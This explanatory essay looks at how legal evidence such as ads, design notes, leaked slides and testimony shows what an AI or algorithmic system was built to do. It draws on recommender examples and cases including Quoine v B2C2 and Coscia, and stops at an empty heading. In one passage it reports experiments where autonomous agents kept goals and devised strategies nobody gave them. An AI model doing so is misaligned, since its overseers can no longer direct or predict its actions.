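# Developer statements and internal documents as evidence of what an AI system was built to do

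## What it means to say what a system was built to do

Courts and regulators often have to decide what an algorithm was for. A judge in a price-fixing case may need to know whether landlords or hotels used pricing software to coordinate with rivals, and a safety regulator whether a program is a medical device. The evidence comes from the system's code, training data and outputs, and from what companies say about the system in advertisements, sales training, design notes, emails and testimony.

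In 2018, a Facebook team showed senior executives a slide that said, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness," as Horwitz and Seetharaman reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020). Litigators call an internal record like this a hot document, meaning that its wording seems to admit the purpose an opponent alleges. But the team was describing the feed's effect on people and warning against it. The only aim mentioned in the slide's next line is to win users' attention and keep them on the platform longer. So the slide may be good evidence that the feed divided people but poor evidence that anyone wanted it to. Whether the effect or the intention matters depends on what "built to do" means, and the phrase can mean four things.

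### Four senses of "built to do"

Suppose an online homeware shop commissions a recommender, a program that chooses which products each visitor sees. The owners want customers to find things they will be pleased with. This is the **developer's purpose**, meaning what the people who built or commissioned a system wanted it to achieve.

Pleasure is hard to measure, so the engineers tell the program to maximise clicks. This is the **specified objective**, meaning the formula, rule, reward signal or written instructions that the engineers gave the system. The program estimates how likely each visitor is to click on each item and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top of the page.

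Suppose a tea towel draws 4 clicks in 100 showings, and a mould-testing kit with a picture of a blackened wall draws 9. The program learns to show mould kits, gas alarms and window locks first, though nobody wrote a rule about alarming goods. This tendency is **learned behaviour**, which is what a trained system tends to do, whether or not anyone specified it. Worried customers buy the kits, then return them once they calm down, and returns rise from 5% of orders to 9%. The extra returns are an **effect**, something that happens in the world when people use the system.

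A real system's training objective can differ from its purpose. Recommenders commonly train on clicks and views as a stand-in for what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (*Functional Misalignment*, 2026) explains that this stand-in is imperfect because high-volume behaviour mostly reflects fast, reactive choices. An observer also cannot infer the purpose from the objective. Around 2011–2012, YouTube switched from optimising mainly for click-through rate to optimising for watch time and session length. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), two accounts of the reason coexist in the research literature and YouTube's public statements. Both may be true, but they differ on whose interests the new target mainly served.

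Written instructions make it even harder to distinguish a system's purpose from its specified objective. A company can now steer a recommender that uses a language model by writing to it in plain English. An instruction such as "suggest things this customer will be glad to own" is still a specified objective, though it reads like a statement of purpose, and the system may not meet it. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) cautions that results may still differ from what such an instruction means, and that the differences may become harder to detect.

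A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how a change to a recommender can have the opposite of its intended effect (Luo, Yao and Zhang, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026). The company wanted people to use the platform less at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week, it raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender having previously shown some users too little celebrity material to detect that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender changed those users' feeds in response. A memo recording that the campaign was supposed to reduce late-night use would have been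 true, but it would not have helped a reader predict what the system went on to do.

### What each kind of document can show

People write documents for particular readers, and the reader usually determines which of the four senses a document can speak to.

| Document | What it can speak to | Main reason for care |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | The purpose the company wants buyers to believe in | Much of it is puffery, sales talk too vague or boastful for a reasonable buyer to rely on as fact |
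| Sales pitch | The use the seller urged on a particular customer | Salespeople may know little about the code |
| Customer training | The use the company taught, and the effect it expected | Customers may ignore the training |
| Design document | The specified objective, sometimes with the purpose behind it | Engineers may have changed the system since |
| Experiment report | Learned behaviour and effect, and what the company knew by a given date | The result holds for one version and one set of users |
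| Internal message | One person's purpose or knowledge at one moment | The writer may have been joking, guessing or without any say |
| Sworn testimony | Any of the four, if the witness had first-hand knowledge | The witness speaks after the dispute began, often with a stake in it |

An advertisement for the homeware shop ("we find what you'll love") is some evidence of what the owners wanted, but no evidence of what the recommender learned. The same caution applies to the slogans RealPage used to sell its rent-setting software to landlords. A chat message in which one engineer writes "fear sells, lol" is harder to interpret. It may show that the engineer had noticed the learned behaviour, but whether it shows the shop's purpose depends on the engineer's role and on when the law treats one employee's purpose as the company's.

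Some documents are evidence of both a system's purpose and its specified objective. TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote an explainer for non-technical colleagues, "TikTok Algo 101". An employee passed it to The New York Times, and the company confirmed that it was authentic. *What Makes TikTok Tick* summarises the company's primary goal as adding daily active users, and the main factors behind that number as time spent in the app and repeat visits. The goal is a purpose, and the two measures are close to a specified objective. They are not the full objective, because the engineers noted, in a passage that Gizmodo reproduced, that their equation was "highly simplified" and the real one much more complicated. The explainer is therefore strong evidence of TikTok's goal and weaker evidence of the formula.

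Facebook's 2018 slide belongs with the experiment reports. Horwitz and Seetharaman also describe a 2016 presentation that belongs there, by Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at the company. Lee reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's own recommendation tools. This is a measured effect, and its date matters almost as much as the number because some people inside the company knew about the effect from then on.

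### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

Most such documents reach the public through litigation, and reports of a case often fail to distinguish what one side has alleged from what a court has found. The stages of a US civil case establish very different things. Suppose a customer sues the homeware shop, claiming that it built the recommender to frighten people into buying.

The case opens with a **complaint**. Its allegations are claims that no court has yet found to be true. A complaint may quote internal documents if the plaintiff already has them, but the plaintiff chooses which passages to quote.

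The shop may answer with a **motion to dismiss**. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would give the customer a legal claim. A ruling on the motion therefore settles little about what a system was built to do. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), the plaintiff was the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people whom Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015. Her complaint alleged that Facebook had explicitly designed its algorithm to recommend harmful content, and that the design helped to radicalise Roof. In February 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her suit. Judge Keenan's opinion took the factual allegations as true and rejected the injury claims on two grounds. Section 230, a federal statute, shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content, and the complaint had not plausibly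 tied Facebook's conduct to the killings. No court decided whether Facebook had designed its algorithm that way. Surviving the motion would not have proved the allegation either, because a claim need only be "plausible on its face" to proceed.

In **discovery**, the next stage, each side must hand over relevant documents and data, and witnesses answer questions under oath. The "fear sells" message would come out here. Producing it shows that the message exists, but the parties can still argue about what it means.

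Either side can then ask for **summary judgment**, a ruling without a trial. The judge views the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion and asks whether there is a genuine dispute over a fact that matters. The judge grants the shop's motion if no reasonable jury could find for the customer on that evidence. In denying it, the judge decides only that a reasonable jury could find for the customer, not that it should.

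A judge or jury weighs the competing evidence only at **trial**, and usually decides what happened by asking what is more likely than not. A judge gives written findings, but a jury may announce only who won unless the court asks it specific questions. A jury verdict against the shop may therefore leave unclear whether it rested on the frightening pictures, a misleading returns policy or both.

Most cases end in a **settlement** before they get that far. The shop pays, or promises to change the recommender, and typically admits nothing. A settlement establishes what the parties agreed to do, but even a large payment is weak evidence of the recommender's purpose, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial it expected to win.

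### Laws that define purpose by documents

In some fields, the legal definition of purpose refers to specific documents. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 3*, point 12, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions for use, "promotional or sales materials and statements" and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, added new definitions to the article, but in August 2026 the *Article 3* text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website still had the same wording on intended purpose.

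The definition has legal consequences because a system's intended purpose helps decide whether it counts as high-risk and carries the heavier duties. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, told CEE Legal Matters in *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* that the provider of a general-purpose system could argue that it had not designed the system for a high-risk use. The argument fails if the provider's documentation refers to that use. A promotional claim in a brochure can therefore change a company's legal position even if its engineers never had that use in mind.

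The Act's list does not include an engineer's private messages, and the Act leaves some questions about intention open. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the neighbouring definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for not making clear whose intention counts, whether someone must state it in advance, and whether a regulator may infer it from results a company foresaw but did not aim for. The first complaint seems overstated, because point 12 names the provider, but the other two stand.

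The US rule on medical products is older and broader. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must often decide whether a product is a drug or device at all, which depends on its intended use. Under 21 CFR 801.4 (*Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR), intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Their statements can show this intent, as can the product's design or composition and the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA first issued such a rule in 1952 and revised the text in 2021. Its Federal Register document *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) explains that any relevant source counts and that past cases had drawn on marketing memoranda, statements in training sessions and admissions. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) lists "internal firm documents" among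 the possible evidence, along with claims that a firm never made to the public.

Companies objected that only promotional claims should count as evidence of a product's purpose. The FDA replied that sellers would then hide their purpose by saying nothing or by lying. It pointed to a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic marijuana as incense labeled "not for human consumption". The trial judge told the jury to consider all the relevant information and ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, and the jury convicted. A product's design can also contradict its label. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer claims that a medical spacer releases one liquid, but has sized its holes for a thicker liquid with a different active ingredient.

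Under the rule, a firm does not intend an unapproved use of its approved device just because it knows doctors use the device that way. That knowledge is evidence of intent, which the FDA may combine with other evidence. This limit is directly relevant to algorithms.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

A rival tradition would disregard the documents when deciding what a system is for. The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does, and used it in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. In a 2001 lecture, later published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), he called it "bald fact" and a better starting point than the usual attributions of good intention. Beer saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. In *Systems* (2024), Dash advises starting from the assumption that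 a system's outputs are exactly what its makers designed it to produce.

The dictum implies that the purpose of the homeware shop's recommender is to alarm people and fill the warehouse with returned mould kits. Nobody wanted that, and it costs the owners postage. The blogger Scott Alexander made the general objection on Astral Codex Ten in 2025. A cancer hospital's purpose is to cure all its patients, even if it cures only two-thirds of them. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers. On this view, the dictum ignores the difference between aiming and succeeding, and between a goal and a side effect.

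Alexander collected many responses from Beer's defenders in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title abbreviates the dictum. Some treat the dictum as a method for studying a system as a black box, ignoring what people say about it. In reply, Alexander in effect argues for consulting documents. The US ban on selling advanced chips to China is equally consistent with wanting to slow Chinese AI and wanting to protect Chinese buyers from bad chips. Stated goals and the record of who lobbied for the ban can distinguish these motives when behaviour alone cannot.

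The better defence, made by a commenter, is that once the people in charge know what a system does and keep it running, they have tacitly accepted the outcome as its real purpose. That goes too far, since the bus company also knows that its buses emit carbon dioxide, and that is not their purpose. Still, the decision to keep a system running is the right evidence to look at. If the shop's analyst reports the returns in March, and in April the owners keep the recommender because sales are up, the April decision is better evidence of their purpose than the original brief. Beer is also right that no brochure or design note can establish what a system has learned to do or what effects it has; someone has to observe the system. But the developer's purpose is a fact about people, and their words are often the best evidence of it.

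Horwitz and Seetharaman report, from internal documents and people familiar with the events, that Facebook executives largely shelved the research. One proposal would have reduced the reach of content favoured by hyperactive, mostly partisan users. Mark Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weighting by 80%. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, said that he had been trying to make the vetting more rigorous and worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. If the account is right, senior people had heard that the system divided users and accepted some of that division for the sake of other goals. That would be more than Facebook's slide could prove alone, but it would not show that they wanted to divide users.

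## Deciding what must be proved and whose purpose counts

How much a system's purpose matters in court depends on the legal claim. A customer who sues the homeware shop for misleading her doesn't have to show that anyone meant to, but a rival who accuses the shop of trying to monopolise the trade in tea towels must prove that the shop intended to monopolise it. In the table, which covers US law, "purpose" means the developer's purpose.

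| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Role of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in restraint of trade (Sherman Act, section 1) | Separate firms agreed, and their agreement unreasonably restrained trade | Helpful in civil cases; criminal prosecutors must prove intent |
| Attempted monopolisation (Sherman Act, section 2) | Anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success | Required |
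| Disparate treatment | A protected trait, such as race or sex, was a reason for the decision | Required, though ill will is not |
| Disparate impact | A practice produced unequal results that the defendant cannot justify | Irrelevant to liability |
| Deception (Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5) | A claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Not required; helpful if the seller meant to imply the claim |
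| Defective design | In many states, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Not required; helpful on which risks the maker foresaw |
| Penalties that depend on knowledge | The defendant knew the relevant facts or, under some laws, recklessly ignored them | Knowledge required; purpose helpful |

Claimants have relied heavily on disparate impact in algorithm cases because it requires no evidence of motive, though federal agencies have now retreated from enforcing it. The last row covers claims where liability and punishment follow different rules. For example, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a copyright claimant need not prove intent to infringe, but that wilful infringement can raise statutory damages to $150,000 per work.

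Section 1 is the least straightforward. Firms that each decide alone to copy a rival's prices have not agreed to anything, so a message between them may matter as evidence of a shared commitment, whatever their motives. If they agreed to fix prices, a court will normally condemn the agreement without asking why they made it. For most other agreements, the court weighs the effects on competition, and evidence of purpose can help it do so.

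The classic statement of why courts consider intent comes from *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918). Under a rule of the Board, a grain exchange, members buying grain still on its way to Chicago had to pay the closing price from the end of the afternoon session until trading opened the next day. The government called this price-fixing, and the trial judge struck out the Board's account of the rule's history and purpose. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have considered that account, and upheld the rule. Justice Brandeis explained that intent, good or bad, would not decide whether a rule was lawful, but that knowing it may help a court "to interpret facts and to predict consequences".

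On this view, a memo predicting that a pricing program will stop customers from undercutting each other is useful as a forecast by someone who knew the product. Its value depends on how good the forecaster was. The video platform that enlisted celebrities to tell its users to go to bed clearly meant to reduce late-night use, but late-night use went up. Once the effects can be measured, the forecast should count for less.

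### The programmer's knowledge

Where a claim does require purpose or knowledge, a court must decide whose purpose or knowledge counts. Lawyers use the term **attribution** for treating people's purpose or knowledge as that of a company or its system. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the right person was unusually easy to identify because one man had designed almost all of the program in dispute.

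Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making orders, which are standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market liquid. B2C2 traded there using software designed by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen foresaw that the order book might sometimes be too empty for the program to calculate a price, so he gave it a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, another cryptocurrency, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

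In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program, which stopped placing new orders. Over six days the order book thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the earlier rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

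Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side knew the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court may also set a contract aside if one side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew these contracts were being made.

The majority, in a judgment by Chief Justice Menon, looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges traced the output back to the person who had programmed it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to exploit that mistake. They considered the whole period from the programming until the contract was formed, so a programmer who learned of a mistake later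 and left the program running to profit from it would also meet the test.

Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The judge also found that he had not thought about borrowers whose positions the exchange might forcibly close, and that he did not see a real possibility that anyone would accept the price. The judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They also held that the customers' mistake concerned how the exchange would work, not a term of the contract, which alone was enough to defeat the common-law version of the defence.

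Lord Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He objected that the majority's approach required either prophetic foresight of these particular trades or a belief that every possible trade at the deep price must be a mistake. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Such a trader would obviously have concluded that a system had broken down, and no innocent third party stood to lose, so Lord Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

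The judges drew opposite conclusions from an email that B2C2 sent Quoine on the morning after the trades, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance thought it showed that B2C2 recognised the error at once. The majority replied that the email came too late to show what Boonen knew when the contracts were made, and that he would hardly have been alarmed if he had set a trap and it had worked. The majority are more convincing about what the program was for. Lord Mance's stronger point is that a court can decide whether a bargain should stand without settling what anyone built the program to do.

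### The customer's instructions

Boonen designed the software and was a director of the company that used it. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, a 2017 decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, different people held those roles. Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs from a designer, Jeremiah Park. Prosecutors charged Coscia with fraud and with spoofing, which is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it.

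The programs placed a small order that Coscia wanted to fill and then large orders on the other side of the market, which made supply or demand look greater than it was. In one round he sold five copper contracts at a price his large buy orders had helped to create. The programs then switched sides, offered 184 contracts for sale to push the price down, and bought five back at a lower price. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks in 2011, Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

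Coscia said that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded on them. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. A high cancellation rate was therefore weak evidence of what he intended when he placed an order, and the prosecution needed other evidence as well.

Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were meant to "pump" the market. The code was consistent with this account. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order was filled or a large one began to fill. When investigators asked Coscia why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The trading results were also consistent with Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of the small orders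 were filled but only 0.08% of the large ones.

The jury convicted him, and he received a three-year sentence. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit asked only whether a rational jury could have found the intent proved, and held that it easily could. The judges stressed that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing and that the jury could weigh it all together. In August 2025 the same court again held that spoofing is fraud, rejecting an appeal by three former JPMorgan traders, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* (2025).

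Park wrote the code, but the jury had to decide what Coscia intended. His case also helps to explain what the *Quoine* majority meant by the programmer. They were looking for the person who decided what the program should do, who may never have written any code. Instructions to an engineer can therefore be better evidence of purpose than the engineer's own opinions. Coscia's instructions were especially strong evidence because the code and the trading records matched them.

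### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

In a large company, the purpose behind a system seldom belongs to one person, as it did with Boonen and Coscia. One team chooses the objective, another trains the model, a third reads the complaints, and the directors see revenue figures. Under the traditional approach, identification theory, a court looks for a person senior enough that their state of mind counts as the company's. Elise Bant, a law professor, told the University of Western Australia that big companies can easily turn that search into a game of "Where's Wally?", especially if they use automation or AI.

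Bant's alternative is "systems intentionality", which she presented in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) as a break with identification theory. People work out one another's intentions largely from conduct, and a company can act only through routines. If it designs a routine, pays for it and keeps it going, the routine itself embodies the company's intention and is not just evidence of what a director had in mind. As Bant puts it in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), companies manifest their states of mind through their systems "in the dual sense of reveal and instantiate".

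This theory has two advantages. A company cannot escape responsibility by dividing its knowledge among employees so that nobody has all of it. It also cannot rely on a good policy that nobody follows, because the theory is based on what the company does every day. Bant told readers of ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, that replacing the board would not be enough to reform a delinquent company, which would have to change its systems and add ways of checking them.

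The theory reached the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran a college whose students paid their fees with government loans. The college changed its enrolment process, removing safeguards against a known risk that people would be enrolled without realising it or would be unsuited to the course, and could then claim those students' fees from the government. Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct* puts the revenue from such students at about $54 million. The college admitted only that its processes were "imperfect", but Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* reports that all seven judges held that it had acted unconscionably.

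Justice Gordon cited Bant's work and wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman separately reached a similar position, which he called "systems liability", and said it allowed a court to find a corporate state of mind without evidence about a responsible individual. Bant says two more judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis, which would make a majority, but concedes that the endorsement was "partial and constrained" because the court decided only the issues before it.

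The facts also suited the theory. People at the college knew the risk, and people there removed the safeguards, so the intention inferred from the system was close to one that a court might have found in an individual's mind. The court still had to examine an individual's knowledge separately, because systems intentionality can establish what a company intended but not what a particular person knew. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a judge may penalise a person who was "knowingly concerned" in a company's breach. The court held that this covered Mr Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, who had been the college's acting chief executive for part of the period.

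### Doing without intention

Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, worry that AI could let companies escape every law that depends on a state of mind, because AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If a law is broken only when someone acts knowingly, a company might avoid liability by giving the job to a program instead of an employee.

They propose two ways to close the gap. Where a law requires intent, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to act reasonably. Stricter duties would remain, so a firm that used a program to manage clients' money as their fiduciary would still owe them the highest care.

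Neither technique is new. If someone throws a brick into a crowd, a court can find that he meant to hit somebody even if he never confesses. A driver who meant well can still be negligent, and contract law generally goes by what a party appeared to intend. Ayres and Balkin argue that when the law does require proof of a person's actual state of mind, it is usually to protect human liberty. In US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth, because a lower standard would deter people from speaking. That reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits.

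But the people who build and use a program pay the damages, and they can be frightened. An engineer who faces liability for any unreasonable design may drop useful features as well as harmful ones. Ayres and Balkin would accept some of that caution in order to make companies bear the risks they create, and for many harms that is a reasonable tradeoff. When a chatbot generates a false claim that a real person committed a crime, it seems more useful to ask whether the maker tested and filtered the model properly than whether the chatbot was malicious.

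The proposal works less well where the law prohibits the purpose itself. Disparate treatment means using race or sex as a reason for a decision. If courts asked only whether an employer had taken reasonable care to avoid unequal results, the claim would come close to disparate impact. The proposal has the same difficulty with attempted monopolisation, because a firm may well foresee that it will win most of a market by being better than its rivals.

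Human purpose still matters under the proposal, however. Ayres and Balkin apply ordinary defamation law, with some adjustments, to a person who publishes what a chatbot wrote, because people who write prompts have intentions. On their account, a person who words a prompt to smear a public figure, without caring whether the result is true, acts with malice. The prompt would be evidence, much as Coscia's instructions to Park were.

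In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to experiments in which autonomous AI agents held on to goals and developed strategies that nobody had given them. They therefore propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. This would not make the system a legal person. Responsibility could still fall on developers, deployers, integrators or users, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

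### A model whose behaviour nobody wrote

The homeware shop's recommender is a hard case for all of these approaches. The engineers set it to maximise clicks, and it learned to show people mould kits and gas alarms, a behaviour nobody chose.

The *Quoine* test is hard to apply to trained models because the court described a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input and does only what its programmer told it to do. B2C2's software had both properties, but a trained model can have the first without the second. If the shop stops training its recommender and removes any randomness, the same visitor with the same history will see the same gas alarm every time, although no engineer decided that she should. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses whose state of mind should count when a company contracts through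 a program that is not deterministic. The same problem arises with a predictable model whose outputs no programmer specified. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have minds of their own.

The majority's rule about later knowledge applies better to a trained model. Nobody at the shop knew about the mould kits when the engineers wrote the training code, but the analyst had noticed the returns by March. If the owners then read the report and left the recommender unchanged because frightened customers were good for sales, a court could examine that decision much as it would have examined Boonen's if he had noticed the empty order book and kept quiet. The monitoring reports may therefore be better evidence of purpose than the original design note.

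Under Bant's theory, the relevant system is larger than the model. It includes the choice to train on clicks, the weekly meeting to review sales but not returns, and whatever the shop does with complaints. One can reasonably conclude that the shop intended to sell whatever people clicked on, but it is much harder to find an intention to alarm them before anyone has noticed the pattern. Using the theory to find one anyway would give legal force to Stafford Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. It is safer to apply the theory to practices that a company chose, or kept after learning what they did.

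Ayres and Balkin can deal with the recommender most easily. They would ask whether a reasonable shop would have checked what its program was promoting and looked at the returns. A court could answer that from test plans and incident reports, without having to find a guilty engineer. Their presumption of intention is riskier, because almost any tendency can look foreseeable to someone who already knows about it. A court that uses the presumption should say that it is ascribing an intention, so that nobody later cites the ruling as a finding that the shop wanted to scare people.

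Gervais and Nay's approach might matter if the recommender kept finding new ways to show alarming goods after the engineers had tried to stop it. That persistence would be good evidence of learned behaviour, and some evidence that the shop did not want it.

### A buyer who sets the controls

Now suppose the shop rents the recommender from a vendor instead of building it. The vendor's control panel has a slider that sets how strongly the recommender promotes "urgent" products. The default is 2 out of 10, and the shop moves it to 9.

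The *Quoine* majority drew on a 2007 English case with a similar division of labour. Insurers had agreed the criteria that another company's software would use to offer quotes and issue policies. The court held the insurers to the policies, even though they did not know about each one when the software issued it. By the same reasoning, the shop should be responsible for what the recommender does within the settings the shop chose, but this responsibility does not show what the shop wanted.

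The slider is better evidence of that. Moving it to 9 is an instruction, like Coscia's request for a decoy, and the vendor's logs may record who gave it and when. But the purpose behind the instruction depends on what the shop thought "urgent" meant. An owner who believed it referred to next-day delivery had quite a different purpose. If the shop had left the slider at 2, the setting would be better evidence of the vendor's wishes than of the shop's, unless somebody at the shop had considered the alternatives and decided to keep it.

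Ayres and Balkin would give each company a duty that fits its role. They compare the companies that train, adapt and offer a model to the firms that together make a finished product. The vendor would have to design the slider sensibly and allow for foreseeable misuse, and the shop would have to use it with care. This approach works well for dividing the cost of an injury, but it does not help a court decide which of the two wanted customers to be frightened.

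Bant's theory applies easily to the shop alone, since a rented program can be as much a part of its routine as one it built. Applying the theory to the vendor and all its customers together is riskier. Bant argues that corporate groups, and looser networks of independent companies, can operate as coordinated systems that manifest a state of mind, typically the parent company's. But a parent usually has power over its subsidiaries, while a hundred shops that rent the same recommender may have nothing else in common. In a case under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the claimant has to prove that separate firms agreed, and a court that inferred a common intention from their shared software alone would be assuming that agreement.

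A claimant needs evidence that connects the vendor's purpose to each customer. The statement in a vendor's internal memo that the slider "makes people panic-buy" is good evidence of what the vendor knew, and perhaps of what it wanted. It becomes evidence against the shop if the vendor repeated the point to the shop in a sales call or training session before the shop moved the slider to 9.

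## Getting the documents and having them admitted

The vendor's memo about panic-buying can help a claimant only if she obtains it and the judge admits it as evidence. There are several ways to get such a document, and some are open only to regulators or people who have already sued.

### Routes to the records

Anyone can collect **public material**, such as advertisements, help pages, patents, research papers and remarks to investors, but it seldom shows more than the company wanted outsiders to know. Companies also rewrite their web pages, so a claimant may need an archived copy, such as one from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, to prove what the company promised there on the day she bought the product. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a judge could not simply assume such a copy was accurate, and that someone who knows how the archive works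 had to vouch for it.

Regulators can demand records before they sue anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce documents, answer written questions and send witnesses. The agency must generally keep the material confidential while it investigates, but a customer who sues the company can ask it for copies of whatever it gave the agency.

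Only the parties to a lawsuit can use **discovery**, but it yields the most material, including drafts, databases, logs and sworn testimony. In federal court, a request must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Parties can also subpoena outsiders, such as the vendor of a rented recommendation system. A plaintiff who loses on a motion to dismiss, as Pinckney's daughter did against Meta, usually gets no discovery.

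**Leaks** need no court order. Facebook's 2018 slide and "TikTok Algo 101" both reached the public through newspapers. A claimant can quote a leaked document in her complaint, which may give her enough detail to survive a motion to dismiss. But the leaker chooses what to pass on and may leave out a reply that changes the document's meaning. Whistleblowers also run a legal risk, because US trade secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation, but this protection doesn't cover giving the secret to a reporter.

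**Unsealing** makes public the documents that parties filed under seal. When the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in 2023, their public complaint was heavily redacted. A fuller version appeared just over a month later, as Courthouse News reported in *Amazon artificially spiked prices and interfered with antitrust investigation, FTC claims*. That version quoted internal studies of advertising and described a pricing algorithm codenamed Project Nessie.

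### What to ask for besides email

A good request names the records sought and their custodians, the people or teams who hold them. A request for every email about the homeware shop's recommender would produce many irrelevant messages and might miss the file in which an engineer set the program to maximise clicks.

| Record | Likely custodian | What the claimant could learn about the shop |
|---|---|---|
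| Objective function, for every version | Machine-learning engineers | Whether the program ever counted returns against a product |
| Change log, with reasons | Engineers and release managers | Who asked for the switch to clicks, and when |
| Experiment results, including abandoned tests | Data scientists | Whether anyone tested a version that promoted fewer alarming goods |
| Launch decisions | Product managers and executives | What the owners knew when they kept the recommender running |
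| Customer training and sales scripts | The vendor's sales and support staff | How the vendor explained the "urgent" slider |
| Default settings and each customer's changes | The vendor's product team, and the customer | Who moved the slider from 2 to 9 |

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows why it helps to ask directly about purpose. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer let a program called nH Predict override doctors' judgement about care after a hospital stay. They asked for documents on the program's development goals and expected benefits, and on whether the company had designed it to replace doctors' decisions. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that the court granted that request but refused the source code, rules and data. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what UnitedHealth wanted from the program but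 not be able to check how it worked.

What a party receives can also depend on how it words its request. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant's discrimination suit against a maker of hiring software, the plaintiffs asked for data from any evaluation of the tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed to the company's own AI fact sheet, which described statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. This reply would be harder to give if the request defined its terms by what the software does.

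Companies also record decisions in places that a document search can miss. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors, Meta recorded approvals to acquire training data in an internal database and dashboards. The plaintiffs learned of these only because a document Meta had produced contained a hyperlink.

### A study of what claimants could not get

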